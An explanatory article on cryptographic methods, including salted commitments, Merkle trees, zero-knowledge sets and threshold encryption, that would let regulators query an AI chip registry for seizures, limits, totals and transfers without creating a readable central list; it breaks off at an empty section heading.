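# Cryptographic techniques for querying AI chip registries without exposing the records

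## What a chip registry records and what regulators would ask it

A chip registry, or compute registry, records AI chips and who has them. AI chips are specialised processors, such as Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell models, that companies install by the thousand in data centres to train and run AI systems. A holder is a company or public body that possesses registered chips, and the regulator is the authority that queries the registry. A regulator might use the registry to detect diversion, which is the movement of a chip to a place or user that the terms of its export or sale did not permit. It might also want to know how much computing power a company or country has gathered.

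The simplest registry is a database that officials can read. This makes enforcement easier but also gives spies and thieves a single place to look. Cryptographic tools might let a regulator get its answers without a readable list. Threshold encryption requires several keyholders to act together to decrypt data. Private set membership lets someone check whether an item is in a list without showing the item to the list's keeper or seeing the other entries. Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a joint result from figures that each keeps private. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data.

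No published design or pilot appears to apply these tools to AI chips. The evidence on their speed and cost comes from comparable systems, such as an encrypted gun registry and tax-record matching, so any estimates for chips based on it are inferences by analogy.

### The proposals

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives an early and detailed proposal for a chip registry, as part of a scheme for checking that nobody trains a large AI model in breach of agreed rules. Under the scheme, chips occasionally log a trace of the model they are processing, and inspectors examine the logs on a random sample of chips. The inspectors need a list to draw the sample from, so the scheme includes a "chip owner directory" that ties each chip's unique ID to its owner.

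Monitors would start building the directory at the factories. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient AI training, so monitors could count what they produced. They would then track the silicon wafers through cutting and packaging, and if any went missing, the most recent holder would be responsible. Each chip would enter the directory when it reached its final owner, and someone would have to update the entry whenever the chip broke or changed hands. An inspector who asked to see a chip would compare its serial number with the one in the request. A match would show that it is the right chip and that the owner has not quietly resold it. Shavit would leave out private individuals, as long as they own only a small fraction of the chips.

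Shavit also estimated how many chips inspectors would have to examine. For an owner of 100,000 H100 chips and a forbidden training run of about 10^25 arithmetic operations, they would need to examine about 770 chips a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end. For a world stock of 10 million faster chips, the figure is roughly 232,000 a year, which Shavit thought some 232 inspectors could manage (the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021). These estimates assume that the chip directory is complete, because inspectors draw their samples from it and would never select a missing chip, however many inspectors there were.

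A year later, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) listed an international AI chip registry among four ways for governments to see who is developing and using advanced AI. The paper offered the registry as an illustration, and its 19 authors differed widely on which of the paper's ideas, if any, would be desirable. It already listed leaks of sensitive strategic and commercial information among the risks, and it suggested guardrails including privacy-preserving technology and limiting the rules to industrial-scale computing.

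Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine how governments such as those of the United States and China could check each other's compliance with treaties. They recommend tracking chips and their supply chain over searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow, while hidden data centres may be hard to find and developers are learning to spread one training run across many sites. Governments would first establish where the chips are, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the factories, and then keep watch over them with cameras or with location checks built into the chips. Scher and Thiergart think inspections could begin at once, but that the built-in checks probably need better protection against tampering. They also assume that the cheats will be states with large resources, so any registry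 would need to be very secure.

The purposes of these proposals imply what a record must hold, though the proposals do not specify a file format. Shavit's minimum is the chip's serial number and holder. A record also needs the chip's model, because a limit on computing power has to count an old chip for less than a new one, and its site, because an export approval names a destination. A history of transfers, with the date, seller and buyer of each, lets an investigator trace a chip back to the point where it left the permitted route.

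### The legal position in December 2026

The closest measure to a registry in the United States is the Chip Security Act, which was still a bill on December 4, 2026. It would require the Commerce Department to ensure that someone tracks the location of exported AI chips or keeps an inventory of them, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 leaves many details unspecified. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main clauses. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that go to a foreign country or change hands inside one. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably, as far as practicable, whether someone has illegally diverted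 the chip. It can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination qualify. As Rehman reads it, the department need choose only one of about four options. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise but raises a fair objection that a holder who can predict the audit can move incriminating items off the site beforehand.

This wording lets the Commerce Department decide whether to create a central registry of exported chips. The department could choose location checks and collect no inventories. It could have holders keep inventories at each site that are never combined. Or it could gather the inventories in Washington, which would create a central registry even if the department called it something else.

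Supporters are trying to pass the bill as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the defence bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of it. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the Asia provisions in the two versions. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which relayed the news from Politico. According to Faisal, this was the last approval the measures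 needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them. Congress had yet to release the compromise text, though observers expected it within days. The March wording is therefore a guide to the coming duties, but the final ones may differ.

On November 30 Nvidia announced a new condition for foreign neoclouds (companies whose business is renting out AI chips). They will have to run a Nvidia program called Fleet Intelligence, which can keep track of their processors so that American officials can audit them. No statute requires this of Nvidia's customers, but the policy suggests that a readable inventory of many exported chips could exist before any legislature decides who should keep one.

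### An invented registry of 10 million chips

Suppose a registry covers 10 million chips and 300 holders. One holder declares 120,000 chips, and the legal limit is 150,000. Customs officers have opened a suspicious shipment and read 500 serial numbers off the hardware inside.

The example is invented, but 10 million chips is a reasonable order of magnitude for a worldwide registry in 2026. Shavit used the same figure in 2023 for the world's stock after several more years of production, and most of those years have now passed. The figure was more than five times the 2022 stock, which must therefore have been under two million. The real number could be well above 10 million, and it depends on which chip models the rules cover.

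At 200 bytes a record, the whole registry takes up 2 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick, so one bribed clerk or one successful intrusion is enough to leak all of a readable central copy. A foreign intelligence service would learn where a country keeps its computing power, and so what to infiltrate or, in a war, to bomb. Thieves would get the addresses of buildings full of small, expensive goods, and competitors could see how fast a rival was expanding. A smuggler could check which serial numbers the authorities already knew. The victims could do little afterwards, because a data centre cannot be moved as easily as a stolen password can be changed. Between rival states, the problem arises before any leak, because every inspecting and inspected party has to trust Shavit's directory, and it is hard to imagine Washington or Beijing handing the other a readable map of its data centres.

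### Four queries

A regulator can answer most of its questions without the map, though. Four queries cover the main uses. In the systems that could answer these queries, a custodian is an organisation that keeps part of a key or part of the data and that the other parties trust not to collude.

| Query | Who must learn the answer | What must stay hidden, and from whom |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure lookup: is this seized chip in the registry, and under whose name? | The regulator, for the 500 seized chips | All other entries, from the regulator; the 500 serial numbers, from custodians and holders |
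| Limit check: does this holder have more than 150,000 chips? | The regulator, as a yes or a no | The figure of 120,000 and the sites, from the regulator, the custodians and other holders |
| Total: how many chips do the 300 holders have together? | The regulator, and perhaps treaty partners or the public | Each holder's own count, from everyone else |
| Transfer match: do sellers' and buyers' records of the same sales agree? | The regulator, for the records that disagree | Sales that agree, from the regulator and the custodians; a firm's other dealings, from its trading partners |

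In the seizure lookup, the query is as sensitive as the answer, because a custodian's employee who could see which serial numbers customs had asked about could warn the smugglers. The query must also be hidden from the chip's holder, who may be the suspect. The answer is only a lead, because the registry names the last holder on record, who may have sold the chip honestly to someone who failed to report it. A serial number with no entry suggests that the number was forged or the chip was never registered.

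The limit check differs in that the holder knows about it and, knowing its own count, can help prove that the count is under 150,000. The regulator has a right to that one fact but no obvious need to know that the holder is 30,000 chips short of the limit, which a competitor planning its own purchases would pay to find out.

The total number of chips that holders declare is useful mainly for comparison with the number produced. Shavit thought that monitors could establish fairly reliably how many advanced chips the world's factories produce. If the factories had shipped 10.4 million and holders declared 10 million in total, the missing 400,000 might have been scrapped, still be in transit or have been diverted. The regulator could find this gap without knowing what any single holder had declared.

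Transfer matching looks for the gap one sale at a time. Say a seller reports sending 2,000 chips to a buyer, and the buyer reports receiving 1,900. The regulator should learn the two names and the 100 serial numbers in dispute. It should not come away with a chart of who supplies whom across the industry, which is what the matching records would amount to. (Two firms that agree to tell the same lie will pass. No cryptography can help there, and whether the entries are true is a separate problem.)

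### The cryptographic concepts

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, while changing a single digit of the input gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two inputs with the same hash, or to work backwards from a hash to data that is hard to guess. In Shavit's inspection scheme, the chip's firmware records only a hash of the chip's memory contents. When an inspector later asks the owner for those contents, the owner cannot pass off different ones, because their hash would not match the recorded one.

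Publishing or storing only hashes of the serial numbers does not protect a registry, because serial numbers are short and often run in sequence. A thirteen-digit serial number has ten trillion possible values, and a good graphics card can compute ten billion hashes a second, so an attacker could hash every possible number in about 17 minutes and see which ones were on the list. Hashing does conceal the contents of a chip's memory, because nobody can guess them.

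In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, and only the recipient's private key can decrypt it. If holders encrypted each record with the regulator's public key, an intruder who copied the file couldn't read it. But the regulator could still read everything, and so could anyone who stole its private key, which is the reason to divide that key among several custodians.

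A second problem is that ordinary encryption makes a registry unsearchable. Good encryption mixes in fresh random data every time, so the same serial number encrypted twice gives two results with no visible connection. This stops an observer from noticing repeats, but it also stops a regulator from finding a seized chip's record by encrypting its serial number and searching the file for a match. Much of the work on encrypted queries is an attempt to allow some searching while keeping the protection.

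A digital signature uses a key pair for a different purpose. The owner of the private key computes a signature on a document, and anyone with the public key can check that this owner signed exactly this text. If buyer and seller both sign a transfer record, neither can later deny having signed it, and no clerk can change 1,900 to 2,000 unnoticed. A signature shows who made a statement, but not whether it is true. It is also reliable only while the private key stays secret. Scher and Thiergart note that if chips sign reports of their own location, anyone who extracts the key from a chip can fake its reports.

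A cryptographic protocol is designed to be secure against a particular kind of opponent. A semi-honest party follows every step correctly but studies everything it receives for clues. A malicious party is also willing to break the rules, for example by sending false intermediate results or quitting partway through once it has seen what it wanted. Protecting against malicious parties usually takes more work, because participants must repeatedly prove to one another that they followed the steps. Shavit describes the owner under inspection as a "covert adversary", one that breaks the rules only if it can still appear compliant. That seems to fit a company that could lose its licence. A registry custodian with auditors and a reputation to protect may be close to semi-honest, but it would be rash to assume that chip holders are, since the registry exists to catch those that cheat.

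Several of the techniques also depend on custodians not colluding. They divide a key or a body of data among custodians so that no single one can read anything. If enough custodians secretly pool what they hold, they can read whatever the division was protecting, and the cryptography will not reveal that they did. Users therefore have to judge the risk of collusion by who the custodians are. Three offices of one ministry answer to the same minister, and a single court order or hacking campaign could reach them all. A trade ministry, an industry association and a foreign government agency have much less in common. Requiring more custodians to cooperate makes collusion harder, but it also makes it easier for one absent or unwilling custodian to block a legitimate query. In a registry under a treaty, rival governments could themselves be custodians, and their distrust of each other would be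 the best reason to think they were not colluding.

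## Committing to an inventory without disclosing it

A chip holder can fix the contents of its inventory on a given date, and let a regulator check single entries later, without handing over the list. To do this, it files a commitment, a short value that it can later open by producing the data behind it. A commitment must be hiding, which means that nobody can work out the data from the short value, and binding, which means that the holder cannot open it to different data.

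### Why a bare hash fails

The hash of a serial number is binding but not hiding, because an attacker can hash every possible number and look for a match. Tom's Hardware, in *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers*, reported 27.7 billion SHA-256 hashes a second for Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card and 15.1 billion for its H200 data-centre chip. At those rates, the gaming card could hash every thirteen-digit number in six minutes and the H200 in eleven.

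Serial numbers also follow patterns, which makes them easier to guess. Nvidia's (2023) guide to finding them shows the numbers of three processors in one machine, and two of the numbers share their first nine digits. Anyone who knew one of those two could find the other in at most 10,000 guesses.

New York City made this mistake in 2014, when officials released data on 173 million taxi trips after replacing the licence and taxi numbers with hashes. The software engineer Vijay Pandurangan knew the format of the original numbers (the licences had only six or seven digits), according to Help Net Security's *Improperly anonymized taxi logs reveal drivers' identity, movements*. Route Fifty's *How a Software Engineer Deanonymized Data on 173 Million NYC Taxi Trips* (2014) reported that reversing the hashes took less than two hours.

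At least one design for tracking chips runs the same risk. *ICtoken* (Balla, Zhao and Koushanfar, 2024) proposes a public ledger that lists a plain SHA-256 hash of each chip's identifier, and argues that someone who reads the whole ledger learns nothing about chips other people hold. That is true if the identifiers are long and random, but not if they are factory serial numbers.

The repair is to hash the serial number together with a secret random value. If *s* is the serial number, *r* the random value and H the hash function, the commitment is

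C = H(*s*, *r*).

To open the commitment, the holder reveals *s* and *r*, and the regulator hashes them and compares the result with C. An attacker who guesses *s* correctly cannot confirm the guess without also guessing *r*. *Options for encoding names for data linking* (2018), a study of how Australia's statistics bureau could disguise people's names, puts the minimum for safety at 2^128 possible inputs. A million RTX 5090 cards would need nearly 400 trillion years to try that many. Every entry needs its own *r*, because opening one entry reveals its *r* and would expose any other entry that used the same one.

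For counts, a different kind of commitment is more useful. In the scheme of the cryptographer Torben Pedersen, a commitment to the number *m* is C = *g*^*m* × *h*^*r*, worked out modulo a large prime, where *g* and *h* are fixed public numbers. Multiplying two such commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the two numbers. A holder with 70,000 chips at one site and 50,000 at another could therefore file two commitments and open only their product. The regulator would learn the total of 120,000 and neither site's figure. (Showing that the total is under 150,000 without opening it at all takes a zero-knowledge proof.)

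### Building a Merkle tree

Filing a separate commitment for each of 10 million chips would take 320 megabytes and reveal exactly how many chips there were. A Merkle tree reduces all of them to a single value of 32 bytes. With four chips, the holder would build it like this:

1. Commit to each record with its own random value, which gives C1, C2, C3 and C4. These are the leaves of the tree.
2. Hash C1 and C2 together to get A, and C3 and C4 together to get B.
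3. Hash A and B together to get the root, and file only the root.

To show later that the third chip was on the list, the holder produces that chip's record and random value, along with C4 and A. The regulator computes C3 from the record and random value, then B from C3 and C4, then the root from A and B, and compares it with the root on file. C4 and A reveal nothing about the other three chips, because they depend on random values the holder has kept secret. A false record would produce a different root, unless the holder could find two inputs with the same hash.

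Each extra level doubles the number of chips the tree can hold. Twenty-three levels hold 8.4 million chips and 24 hold 16.8 million, so a registry of 10 million chips needs 24. Proving that one record is in the tree means sending 24 hashes, or 768 bytes, plus the record itself. Building the tree takes about 20 million hashes, which a laptop can compute in a few seconds.

If no one may hold a readable central copy, no one can build a single tree for the whole registry, so each of the 300 holders in the invented registry would build its own. The holder with 120,000 chips would need a tree with 17 levels. The regulator would store only the 300 roots, which take up 9,600 bytes, instead of 2 gigabytes of records.

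One proposal would do this for AI chips at the factory. Cankaya's blog post *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* asks TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, to put the identifiers of all its AI chips in a Merkle tree and publish the new root after each batch. An insider who later deleted chips from the production database to help smugglers would leave a mismatch with the published root. Cankaya argues that TSMC should start soon, because a record is more credible if it predates the dispute in which someone needs it. Cankaya infers from industry practice that TSMC has a suitable archive. Showing one chip's entry exposes its neighbour's leaf, and the identifiers are easy to guess because they typically encode the wafer and the chip's position on it. TSMC would therefore need to add random values, which Cankaya does not mention.

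### Showing that a chip is not on the list

A regulator with a seized chip may want a holder to show that the chip is not in its inventory. If the holder has sorted its tree by serial number, it can open two adjacent leaves, one with a lower number than the seized chip's and one with a higher number. No other leaf can lie between them, so the chip is not in the inventory.

This gives away more than the regulator asked for. Each proof reveals two serial numbers in the inventory, so anyone who kept asking about the next number up could copy the whole inventory, at about one new entry per question. The position of a leaf shows how many entries come before it, so a question about a very high number reveals the holder's exact count. Sorting by the hash of the serial number does not help, because an attacker can reverse those hashes in minutes. The holder could also put a chip in the wrong place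 and then "prove" it absent, because the regulator cannot see whether the tree is in order.

*Zero-Knowledge Sets* (Micali, Rabin and Kilian, 2003) solved both problems. In its scheme, each possible serial number has one fixed place in a tree, so the holder cannot hide a chip by listing it out of order. The full tree is far too big to build, so the holder builds only the branches that lead to real entries and closes off each empty branch with a special commitment. *Mercurial Commitments with Applications to Zero-Knowledge Sets* (Chase, Healy and colleagues, 2009) later explained why this works. The holder can open such commitments in a "soft" way that does not bind the holder but can never contradict a full opening. When the regulator asks about an absent chip, the holder only then makes up the missing part of the branch and opens it softly. The holder cannot do this for a chip on the list,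 because the real commitments along that branch would contradict the invented ones. The regulator learns only whether the chip is present, and cannot put an upper limit on the size of the list.

The extra privacy takes more computing. Each entry needs up to 512 hashes and 512 modular exponentiations (raising one large number to the power of another) at a typical security setting. One processor core, assumed to do 10,000 exponentiations a second, would need under two hours for 120,000 chips and about six days for 10 million. That is practical, but the software is immature. One open-source version, *ZKS* by smarky7CD, has only 17 recorded changes.

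### The escrow for North Korea

If there are few enough possible entries, a holder can get the same privacy with ordinary hashes by building a tree with a leaf for each, including those with nothing to declare. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, designed such a tree for a dispute much like the one over chip registries. The United States wanted North Korea to declare all its nuclear sites, and North Korea did not want to give an enemy a list of targets.

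In *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (2017), Glaser and Philippe suggested that nuclear states commit early to the number, type and location of their warheads. The states could later use these commitments to document a warhead's history, and inspectors could compare opened entries with what they found at a site, without tagging the weapons.

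The 2019 design places a grid over the map of North Korea, with points one minute of latitude and longitude (roughly a mile) apart. The grid has 420 columns and 360 rows, or 151,200 points. A point's column and row numbers, written in binary and joined, form an 18-bit key whose digits give the route from the root to that point's leaf. North Korea would fill every leaf with a commitment, either to the details of a site or to the fact that there is none. Philippe and colleagues expected only 100 to 200 real sites. All the leaves look alike from outside, so opening one reveals nothing about the rest.

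The entry for a site has layers that North Korea can open at different times. The outer layer contains its random number, a second random number from the inspectors, the type of facility, the coordinates and the status. The inspectors' number proves that North Korea prepared the entry after receiving that number. The outer layer also contains a hash of the inner layer, which lists the warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium at the site. North Korea might open the inner layer only just before an inspection.

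At the start, North Korea would hand over only the root, which fits on a slip of paper. It would stop producing weapons material, leave its weapons where they were and open one site at a time as the talks progressed. Inspectors would visit each site and compare it with its entry in the declaration. North Korea might prefer to begin with sites that the Americans already knew about, although the Americans would learn more about the rest of the declaration from a random choice.

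Challenge inspections cover sites that North Korea might have left out of its declaration. If the United States suspected a place, it would send the coordinates, and North Korea would open the leaf for that location. If the leaf contained a site, the two sides would plan a later visit. If it was empty, North Korea would have to let inspectors in to check that nothing forbidden was happening there. The risk of getting caught gives North Korea a reason to declare every site at the outset.

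The scheme also works for regular declarations. Each time, the state signs its new root together with a hash of the previous signed declaration, so it cannot replace an old declaration without creating a mismatch with the hash in the next one.

In *Verification Without a Treaty*, Patton and Podvig (2025) adapted the escrow for a state that promises to keep 200 of its 300 missile silos empty. The state publishes 200 hashes, one for each empty silo. Every six months, a public source of random numbers picks two of the hashes. The state opens both hashes, then shows satellites that one of the two silos is empty. It cannot influence the choice because it committed to the list before the draw. However, the random values in the worked example have only ten digits, so there are three trillion combinations of silo and value, which one RTX 5090 could try in under two minutes. Patton and Podvig may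 have shortened the values to fit the table, but a state that used values this short would reveal which silos hold its missiles.

### The same escrow for data centres

The design carries over to data centres with little change, although this version is inferred by analogy and nobody has tested it. A one-minute grid over the contiguous United States has about 5.3 million points and needs 23-bit keys. Showing one leaf takes 736 bytes, and a laptop could build the tree in seconds.

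| | North Korea, in the design of Philippe and colleagues | Data centres, by analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 151,200 points, 18-bit keys | 5.3 million points, 23-bit keys |
| First layer | Type of facility, coordinates, status | Holder, coordinates, status |
| Second layer | Warheads, missiles, uranium, plutonium | Number of chips of each model |
| Third layer | None | Root of a further tree of serial numbers |

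The third layer lets inspectors check individual chips. At a site with 30,000 chips, an inspector could read a serial number off a rack and ask for its entry, which takes 15 hashes to verify, without seeing the other 29,999 entries. Scher and Thiergart want inspectors to count chips and check their identifiers in this way, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes checking the owners and locations of randomly sampled chips, from manufacture until destruction. Both checks need a fixed list to compare the hardware with.

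Some details would have to differ. A square mile can contain several data centres, and several companies can rent space in one building, so a leaf must be able to hold more than one entry. Companies also announce many of their large data centres, so the grid would conceal less than it would in North Korea, and the main secret would be the number and type of chips inside. Movement could not be frozen, because companies buy, sell and replace chips all the time. Holders would instead need to file a new root every month or so, and each root would be accurate only for its date.

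### Preventing two versions of one inventory

A holder could build two different trees and file one root with a regulator in Washington and the other with a regulator in Brussels. Each regulator could check any number of entries against its own root without noticing anything wrong.

Certificate Transparency addresses a similar problem for web browsers. A browser trusts a website because a certificate authority has vouched for the site's encryption key, and an authority that vouches for an impostor can do a lot of damage before anyone notices. Authorities therefore submit their certificates to public logs, where website owners can look for forgeries. Each log is a Merkle tree that its operator can add to but not otherwise change, and the operator signs the root each time the tree grows.

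Anyone with a log's old and new roots can check that the operator has only added entries. Suppose the log grows from four entries to six. The operator supplies the hash of the two new entries, and the checker hashes it together with the old root. If the result is the new root, the first four entries are unchanged and in the same order. Larger logs need a few more hashes.

For chips, each holder would put its signed root in a public log every month, and regulators would accept only roots from the log. Two different signed roots from one holder for the same month would prove cheating. The log would contain no chip records, though it would show who the holders are. If the entries included a random number from the inspectors, as in the North Korean design, all the regulators would have to share one number, because different numbers would give even an honest holder different roots.

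The log's operator could also cheat by showing different logs to different regulators. Regulators can catch this by comparing the signed roots they have received. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), a formal analysis, found that such comparisons let an outside monitor detect a log with two versions, but do not stop the operator from creating them. Getting a handful of regulators to compare roots every month would be much easier than getting millions of browsers to do it.

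### Cost and maturity

Hashes, Merkle trees and public logs are mature, and certificate logs use them at a much larger scale than a chip registry would need. One section of a certificate log takes up 5 to 10 terabytes, according to Let's Encrypt's *Introducing Sunlight, a CT implementation built for scalability* (2024). A log that added 300 Merkle roots a month would grow by less than a megabyte a year.

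Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, put the cost of its older logs at nearly a million dollars a year. MerkleMap's *Static Certificate Transparency* counters that the databases should cost $200,000 at most. The first log of a newer, simpler design costs about $10,000 a year to run, according to Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs*. A chip log would have far less data and traffic, so most of its cost would probably be staff and security. Holders would have more work, because they would need to keep accurate records and guard their random values for years.

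### Dependence on the holder

The regulator cannot learn anything from a root alone, so every answer has to come from the holder. To check the 500 serial numbers from the suspicious shipment with only 300 roots on file, the regulator would have to send the numbers to all 300 holders and collect 150,000 answers. The amount of data would be small, but the smuggler's supplier might be one of the 300 and would then know what customs had found.

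A holder can also refuse to answer, go bankrupt or lose its random values. The regulator can at least penalise a failure to answer. Cankaya's working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes that data centres commit to records of their chips' work and that inspectors later ask to see a random sample. If the data are missing or do not match the commitment, the data centre fails the check. Cankaya also sees a difficulty with such strict rules, because cheats will blame malfunctions, but an agreement that treats every malfunction as cheating will soon collapse. Even a strict penalty does not recover the missing record. Recovering it requires someone other than the holder to have a copy, which brings back the danger of a readable central list unless the copy is encrypted and no single organisation can decrypt it.

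## Threshold encryption, in which no single keyholder can open the records

Holders can file a copy of their records encrypted with one public key, and the matching private key is split among several custodians. A set number of custodians, such as two out of three or three out of five, must then cooperate to open a record. The method is based on secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

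### Splitting a secret

Suppose the secret is the number 5, and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. Whoever splits the secret picks a random slope, here 3, and draws the line

f(x) = 5 + 3x,

working modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. At x = 0 the line's height is the secret. The custodians receive its heights at 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14.

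Two points determine a line, so the custodians with 8 and 11 can see that it rises by 3 at each step and that its height at zero is 5, which equals 2 × 8 − 11. The custodians with 11 and 14 get 5 from 3 × 11 − 2 × 14, and those with 8 and 14 get it from (3 × 8 − 14) / 2.

One custodian alone learns nothing. For every possible secret from 0 to 16, exactly one slope gives a height of 8 at x = 1, and all the slopes were equally likely. No amount of computing power changes this. To require three custodians, the splitter uses a curve with two random coefficients, and in general a threshold of *k* takes a polynomial of degree *k* − 1. (Custodians can also calculate with their shares without recombining them, which is one basis of secure multiparty computation.)

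### Making a key that nobody has seen

If one office chooses the line, that office knows the secret and could keep a copy. Distributed key generation removes the need for that office. Suppose the custodians are a trade ministry, an industry association and a foreign agency. Each picks its own secret and its own line, and gives every custodian, including itself, one point on that line. Each then adds up the points it has received.

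| | Point for the ministry | Point for the association | Point for the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry's line, 4 + 7x | 11 | 1 | 8 |
| Association's line, 9 + 2x | 11 | 13 | 15 |
| Agency's line, 9 + 11x | 3 | 14 | 8 |
| Sum, modulo 17 | 8 | 11 | 14 |

The sums are the same as the earlier shares of the secret, 4 + 9 + 9 = 22, which is 5 modulo 17. No custodian has calculated this secret, and none will need to.

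The custodians still need a public key that matches the private key. In ElGamal encryption, the usual choice for electronic voting, the private key is a number *s* and the public key is K = *g*^*s* modulo a large prime, where *g* is a fixed public number. In a toy version, *g* is 8 and the prime is 103. (Powers of 8 modulo 103 repeat after 17 steps, which is why the shares use 17.) Each custodian publishes 8 raised to its own secret, modulo 103, which gives 79, 76 and 76. Anyone can multiply these three numbers modulo 103 to get the public key, 14, which equals 8^5 modulo 103.

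A custodian that publishes last can cheat by generating its own key pair, looking at the other values, and publishing whatever number makes the product equal its own public key. *REACTIVE*, by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, works through a case in which all three custodians must cooperate to decrypt. Two colluding custodians end up with the whole private key, and every check the honest one makes passes. One of the few published descriptions of threshold key generation for elections had this flaw despite a security proof. The voting system Belenios cites that description, but its designers had added a step that happens to prevent the attack.

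The usual repairs are simple ones, in which custodians commit to their values before anyone reveals one, or each proves that it knows the secret behind its value. The original method is safe as long as enough honest custodians check their points. With a threshold of two out of three, an honest majority ensures this. A treaty registry could easily fail to meet that condition, because each government would want a veto and so would push for a threshold that required every custodian.

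### Opening one record

To encrypt a message *m*, a holder picks a random number *r* and files the pair *g*^*r* and *m* × K^*r*. With *m* = 13 and *r* = 6, the toy version gives 9 and 81. The holder needs only the public key for this and has no dealings with the custodians. A regulator with a legal order would open the record as follows:

1. The regulator sends the order and the first number, 9, to the custodians.
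2. The ministry raises 9 to the power of its share, 8, and gets 34. The association raises 9 to the power of 11 and gets 66. These results are partial decryptions.
3. The regulator combines them. The formula for these two shares was twice the first minus the second. Here the shares are exponents, so doubling becomes squaring and subtracting becomes dividing: 34² ÷ 66 = 30, modulo 103.
4. The regulator divides 81 by 30 and gets 13, the message. (13 × 30 is 390, which leaves 81 modulo 103.)

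Neither custodian has revealed its share, and the private key, 5, has not appeared anywhere. The partial decryptions work only for this record. If each custodian sends its partial decryption straight to the regulator, neither custodian sees the record.

A 200-byte record is too long for one ElGamal message, so the holder would encrypt the record with a new symmetric key, then encrypt that key with ElGamal. This would add perhaps 80 bytes per record, increasing the hypothetical registry of 10 million chips from 2 gigabytes to 2.8.

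A custodian could refuse an order it thought improper, although who may issue such orders is a legal question. Custodians also need to know which record they are opening. Anyone can turn an ElGamal ciphertext into a different-looking one with the same contents, so a dishonest official with an order for one company's record could submit a disguised copy of another's. To prevent this, custodians could open only what is on a list of ciphertexts signed by the holders, and each holder could attach a proof that it knows what it has encrypted. Brzuska, Klooß and Woo (2025), in *Threshold Public-Key Encryption*, found that a classic way to protect ordinary encryption against altered ciphertexts does not work in general once several parties share the key, and they offered two alternatives.

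Threshold encryption is no easier to search than ordinary encryption, so customs officers could not tell which of the 10 million ciphertexts belonged to the 500 seized chips. The custodians could decrypt every record to find them, but that would produce the readable list that the encryption was meant to prevent. If the records are filed under the holders' names, a decryption order can cover one company's file, which helps when the regulator already suspects that company.

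### Refreshing the shares

A thief could steal one share this year and another next year. To prevent this, the custodians periodically draw a new random line that passes through zero and add its heights to their shares. With the line 6x, they add 6, 12 and 1 (18 modulo 17), and their shares of 8, 11 and 14 become 14, 6 and 15. The new shares lie on the line 5 + 9x, so the secret is still 5, the public key is unchanged, and no record has to be encrypted again. A thief with the ministry's old 8 and the association's new 6 would calculate 2 × 8 − 6 = 10 instead of 5.

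The custodians can remove a member in the same way, by refreshing the shares without it, and they can also issue a share to a new member. Shoup (2025) describes a deliberately simple method for generating and re-sharing keys that would suit a registry, since it is meant for committees of up to about 13 that need to do this only occasionally.

Refreshing the shares depends on every custodian deleting its old share. The key stays the same, so two custodians that kept their shares from the same year could still open every record, old or new.

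### Adding encrypted counts

A small change to ElGamal lets a regulator learn how many chips all holders have together without opening any one holder's figure. The holder encrypts *g*^*m* instead of *m*, where *m* is its number of chips. Multiplying two such ciphertexts, part by part, gives

(*g*^(*r*₁ + *r*₂), *g*^(*m*₁ + *m*₂) × K^(*r*₁ + *r*₂)),

which is an encryption of the sum. Anyone can multiply the 300 holders' ciphertexts together, and the custodians then decrypt only the product. This gives them *g* raised to the total. To get the total itself, the regulator has to try 1, 2, 3 and so on until one fits, but at 10 million chips a laptop could do this within about a minute.

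Electronic voting systems count ballots this way, and the method has a weakness well known among election researchers. Nobody sees the individual entries, so a voter could submit a ballot worth minus five votes. Security Cryptography Whatever's *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025), a podcast episode with a specialist in voting systems, discusses this example. A chip holder could likewise encrypt a negative count to cancel a rival's or its own subsidiary's chips. Each holder must therefore attach a zero-knowledge proof that its number lies in a sensible range.

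This variant can do little besides addition. In *Complex Elections via Threshold (Fully) Homomorphic Encryption*, Bonte, Nicolas and Smart measured ballot size and casting time for ranked voting in Helios, a web-based voting system that tallies encrypted ballots. The ballot needs an entry for every possible ranking, so with four candidates it was 270 kilobytes and took seven seconds to cast, and with six it was 4.6 megabytes and took four and a half minutes. For such elections they propose fully homomorphic encryption, which allows any calculation on encrypted data, but a registry used only for totals would not need it.

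### The lost election key of 2025

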